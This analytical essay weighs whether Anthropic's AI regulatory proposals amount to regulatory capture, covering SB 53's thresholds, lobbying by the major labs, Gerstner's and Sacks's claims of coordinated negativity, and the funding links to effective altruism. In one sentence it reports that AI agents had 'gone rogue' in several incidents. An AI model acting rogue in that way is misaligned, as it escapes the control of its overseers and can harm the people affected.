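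In August the investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", Kahn reports. Baker later thanked an Anthropic employee for "setting the record straight", but said that people believed the story because it matched Amodei's public messaging. Their willingness to believe it reflects Anthropic's reputation and is very weak evidence of the company's plans.

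*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei answered on X on 15 August. He said that Silicon Valley tends to treat regulation, capture and concentrated power as the same thing, while many people elsewhere think regulation restrains companies. He found both views too simple because a rule's effect depends on what it contains. As a rough analogy, he said that courts can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

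He claimed more specifically that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. The laws it has supported exempt small firms, and the tests it wants are stricter for the most advanced models. He also cited "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on slowing AI development. Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models without constraining developers who are catching up.

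If Anthropic is in the lead, such a limit would cost it money, which counts against the theory that it wants rules for profit. But the limit would only help challengers catch up with the leader. They would then come under the same limit and couldn't overtake it. A leader that fears a rival with more chips is about to pass it might think that protection worth the lost money. Nothing in Amodei's post suggests that this is his reason, but his argument doesn't rule it out.

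Amodei also thinks AI concentrates power with or without regulation. Models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, so the companies with the most chips tend to have the best models. He says open-weight models help somewhat, but whoever runs them still needs chips. Gerstner's forecast about the lion's share rests on a similar view of the market. If they are right, abolishing every AI rule would still leave a few giants, so it would be a mistake to blame regulation for that concentration.

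Ten months earlier, in October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, replied that Anthropic was "one of the good guys" and said Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also trying to deploy AI safely. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Hoffman's venture firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic. Hoffman disclosed this himself. His defence was mostly about character and didn't address how Anthropic's preferred rules would affect its competitors.

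### Does a size threshold protect startups?

Amodei's best evidence is the size threshold. Suppose a safety review costs each company $5 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a lab with revenue of $50 billion and 25% for a startup with revenue of $20 million. If the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the startup pays nothing and the lab still pays $5 million, which puts the lab at a slight disadvantage.

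Real thresholds are more complicated. Amodei gave $500 million as the figure in SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and he said the law completely exempts companies below it. The figure is right but "completely" is too strong. SB 53 has two tests:

- A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. It must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.
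- A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. It must in addition publish and follow a detailed safety framework, and it faces fines of up to $1 million per violation.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations probably costs $100 million or more, so very few small companies will ever meet even the lower test, and the startup in the example almost certainly wouldn't. SB 53 also requires no outside review and gives no official the power to block a model, so the $5 million review is closer to what Anthropic proposed in June.

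That proposal has a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but it covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A new lab with rich backers and no product could spend that much and would then not be exempt. If an agency held up its first model, the lab would have nothing else to sell, while OpenAI or Anthropic could keep earning from its previous model during a similar delay. The leaders probably have most reason to fear this type of rival.

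The example also leaves out firms just above the threshold. The review would cost a firm with $510 million in revenue about 1% of that revenue, roughly a hundred times the large lab's share. That probably wouldn't ruin the firm, but it would give it a reason to stay small or sell to an incumbent. Congress could phase in the duties. An agency would also review Anthropic's thresholds at least once a year, with advice from industry and others, so the current exemption might not last.

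Open-weight models are a bigger omission. Many startups build on models published by large companies that would be above the threshold. A company can't take back a model's parameters once it has published them, so it couldn't obey an order to restrict the model, and its lawyers might well advise it not to publish. The startups would then owe nothing for the review but would still lose the free models their products depended on. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but his post doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they would.

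### Who lobbied for what

In 2025 the leading labs mostly didn't lobby together for regulation, as they should have if they had all wanted it to keep out rivals. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. Anthropic opposed a proposal to block such laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic was also the only major lab to back SB 53, Nolan reports. Amodei says the company helped pass similar transparency laws in New York and Illinois.

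Anthropic still opposes most federal preemption of state AI rules. Its June framework accepts preemption only if Congress passes measures at least as strict as the framework's strongest ones, and only on the narrow subjects those measures cover. This position is hard to reconcile with the version of the capture story in which a big company wants a single friendly regulator in Washington. It better fits the version in which a big company favors rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, since Anthropic can afford to comply with fifty sets of rules.

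The companies and their executives also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, wants light national rules and opposes state ones. Its main backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Meta set up its own political committees to support industry-friendly candidates. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's new proposals on model testing and job losses.

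The larger sums from people at the leading companies went toward opposing new rules. Marc Andreessen, who had warned of a government-blessed cartel, later funded the same group as OpenAI's president, and his firm co-led OpenAI's funding round in March 2026. These ties are evidence against the view that venture investors and leading labs are naturally opposed on this question. Anthropic could still be pursuing regulatory capture while other companies resist it.

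By July 2026 the labs' positions had moved closer together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in about five weeks Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA. Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the private body that American brokerages fund and the government oversees, with reviews that would start out voluntary and might become compulsory. Altman proposed an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

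Axios points out that these three companies already have the lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would have a "much steeper climb". Hassabis's plan looks the most open to capture, because the industry would pay for its own regulator. Amodei said in August that he supported the idea too.

Other incumbents took the opposite position. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, reportedly argued against a federal oversight body. All three had commercial reasons to oppose one. Meta and xAI were trying to catch up with the leaders, and Nvidia sells chips across the industry, so slower AI development would mean fewer orders. Musk's position is less clear, because he also publicly praised Hassabis's plan. Altimeter has held shares in all three men's companies as well as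 in OpenAI and Anthropic, so Gerstner would have had a financial stake in whichever side won.

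## What does Gerstner say about people who campaign on AI risk?

Gerstner has said little about people who campaign on AI risk, and most of it concerns their motives. In May 2026 he asked who was funding protests against data centres, and in September he attributed "negativity" about AI to a political agenda. He doesn't appear to have accused any AI safety group by name.

Gerstner's remarks are easy to misapply because several groups were complaining about AI in 2026. Local opponents of data centres worry mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. AI safety advocates want rules against severe harm, and many want AI development to slow or stop. Lab leaders such as Dario Amodei warn of the same harms while building the models, and they need the data centres that local opponents are trying to block.

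### Protests against data centres

In May Gerstner said that organised activists were behind the protests against data centres. He doesn't appear to have said who he thought was paying them. The hosts of All-In had already raised this suspicion in late 2025. In the episode *Bernie Sanders*, they discussed the senator's call for a moratorium on data centres and then asked whether special interests were "astroturfing", which means paying for a campaign and passing it off as grassroots.

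The protests are organised. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 groups in 24 states that were fighting data centres in early 2025. It estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in under a year. But people who want to stop a building have to organise to have much effect. Data Center Watch also found Republican and Democratic officials opposing data centres in roughly equal numbers, so a single party's agenda is an unlikely explanation.

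It's fair to ask who funds a campaign, whether protesters or developers run it. But to show astroturfing, Gerstner would need evidence that outside money created the protest groups, or that their members don't really mind having a data centre near their homes.

Even if a national donor did pay for some of the protests, it probably wasn't one of the labs. Anthropic announced $50 billion of American data centres in November 2025, and a moratorium would hurt it badly. Safety advocates have more in common with the local groups. A shortage of data centres would slow AI down, and some advocates support a moratorium for that reason.

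### Was withholding Mythos a "marketing stunt"?

Gerstner was a guest on All-In on 10 April 2026, just after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos and declined to release it to the public. The show notes of All-In (2026) include the question "serious or marketing stunt?" but not anyone's answer. A machine-made summary by Synopstream gives Anthropic's reason for withholding the model, which was to let companies find and fix bugs before attackers exploited them, but doesn't name the speaker. Neither source shows Gerstner calling Anthropic's warning a stunt. A month later he defended Anthropic against David Sacks.

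The show notes also link to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI at first held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model nine months later, and no disaster followed. This precedent gave sceptics some reason to doubt the next lab that called its own product too dangerous to sell.

The warning about Mythos was easier to check than OpenAI's. OpenAI was guessing how people might misuse fluent text, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies, which could see for themselves whether the security flaws in their software were real. The publicity surely helped Anthropic too, but that doesn't make the warning false, and with revenue already running at $30 billion a year, the company hardly needed a stunt to find customers.

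### The "political agenda" remark

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). One of his three proposals was to embed independent evaluators in the labs, and Anthropic committed to accepting them (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not back it, and advised, "Run as fast as you can."

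Insider Monkey published Gerstner's response four days after the essay, in *Brad Gerstner Says Latest ‘Negativity’ Around AI is ‘Political Agenda’*. According to the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Brad Gerstner*, he objected to hyperbolic warnings about AI, suggested that some of the negativity was coordinated, and stressed that AI had created jobs and economic growth. This is the profile's paraphrase, so his own wording may have been milder. He doesn't appear to have said whose agenda he meant or given evidence of coordination.

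Sacks went further on the same day. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, which set off the new round of calls for reform. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. This accusation is much more specific than Gerstner's and could in principle be proved, since somebody would have had to plan the resignation with Coxon.

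The executives who asked for a slowdown are an odd group to run a partisan campaign, though politicians did have reasons to talk about AI that month, with midterm elections seven weeks away. Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters of a slowdown. Gerstner was about to invest billions more in Amodei's company.

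Another, simpler explanation for the negativity is that the news was bad. Campaigners can exploit bad news, but they didn't invent it. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) connects the executives' calls with several high-profile incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue.

Public worry also predates the September argument. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Years of campaigning may have contributed, as may films, layoffs and bad experiences with chatbots, but a poll can't separate their effects. The timing does mean that a few weeks of coordinated messaging can't be the main cause. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Parekh discusses, Tim Higgins described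 a "grassroots AI revolt" that big tech companies had failed to notice, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI would go public already "birthed as the bad guys".

Gerstner has given at least one warning about AI himself. In November 2023 he argued that the government should open an investment account for every American child, partly because AI would displace workers. "If they're gonna experience the downside of AI," he told Fortune (2023), "they need to experience some of the upside." He was talking about jobs rather than catastrophe, so this doesn't contradict what he said in 2026, but it would have counted as negativity about AI that nobody had to coordinate.

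### The July statement

Some coordination did take place, fairly openly. In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the number soon passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. They didn't demand an immediate slowdown. SmarterX lists Amodei among the signers, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab.

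Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the statement wasn't purely a staff revolt, and OpenAI employees took little risk by signing it. Signing was probably harder for someone at Meta, whose chief executive was playing down the danger. Two days after the statement made the news, the hosts of All-In's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026) debated whether it was sincere or a strategy for regulatory capture.

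The statement alone can't settle that. Axios describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. A lab that sincerely fears its own technology therefore has a reason to ask for a rule that also binds its rivals. But firms in a cartel have the same problem. Each gains by cheating on an agreement to restrict output, so they too would like a government to enforce it.

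The labs' behaviour that same week looks less like a cartel's. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Huang got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open-weight models on 24 July. Three days later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), both of which help China develop powerful open-weight models. He did not ask for a ban, and The AI Daily Brief quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Within a few days, OpenAI had supported both open-weight models and a possible slowdown. A company can believe in both, but incumbents with a shared plan to close the market would be unlikely to have signed Huang's letter.

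### The charge about effective altruism

The fullest version of the coordination story came from All-In in May 2025, more than a year before Gerstner's remarks. It described a network tied to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most good per dollar and counts AI risk among its main causes. On this account, the same funders support the groups that warn about AI and have links to Anthropic, which had also hired former Biden officials. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks later called this the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gerstner's suggestion of coordination resembles the charge, but he doesn't appear to have endorsed it or blamed effective altruists.

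Many of the connections are real. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds most of the work of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute.

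Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, estimates that a few philanthropists have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She says Open Philanthropy is "by far" the largest donor. The total includes research as well as advocacy, so it doesn't show how much was spent on persuading the public. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that AI has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view.

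Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and is very worried about the technology, answered the All-In episode point by point and rejected the story of a coordinated plot. That story is hard to reconcile with how often safety advocates and Anthropic have been on opposite sides. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans and let the state sue them. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that stopped the state from suing over a poor safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs only after legislators had accepted many of its requests. Some advocates accused the company of weakening the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed anyway. In September 2025 one campaigner, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's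 office to demand that it stop.

If Anthropic and the advocates were working together to get rules too strict for smaller rivals, Anthropic would have had no reason to weaken the bill. Allies sometimes disagree over tactics, so the two could still share some aims, but it is hard to believe they were coordinating to serve a single commercial interest.

### Funding, sincerity and sound policy

Shared funding is weak evidence of insincerity, because donors choose whom to support. A foundation that worries about AI will look for researchers who already share that worry, so the funding alone doesn't show whether money caused the belief. It's more useful to ask what people thought before they had anything to gain. Amodei was a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, when he worked at Google and Anthropic didn't exist. In 2011, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century.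 Both men could have developed commercial motives since, but they didn't adopt the worry to serve those motives.

Funding can still distort a debate in which everyone is sincere. If donors pay fifty people to study catastrophe and nobody to study the harms of delay, legislators will hear much more about catastrophe. That's a good reason to disclose who pays for what, and it applies equally to investors such as Gerstner.

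Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of "weighing corporate BS" and concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking. This is one journalist's judgement, but the record from before Anthropic was founded supports it. The warnings also haven't made the labs popular in Washington. Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026) quotes an Axios report that even officials who favour AI wish its founders would "shut up and just build their products … safely".

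None of this makes Amodei's proposals good. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. The Baptists' sincerity didn't stop the bootleggers from profiting. Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023. A lab leader could sincerely believe in AI regulation and also profit from it.

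Gerstner's case against an approval regime doesn't depend on the claim about a political agenda. Reviews could take too long, or officials could use them to reward friends, even if the people who asked for the reviews were honest. Similarly, if a model can help someone attack a hospital, that is true regardless of who paid for the research that discovered it.
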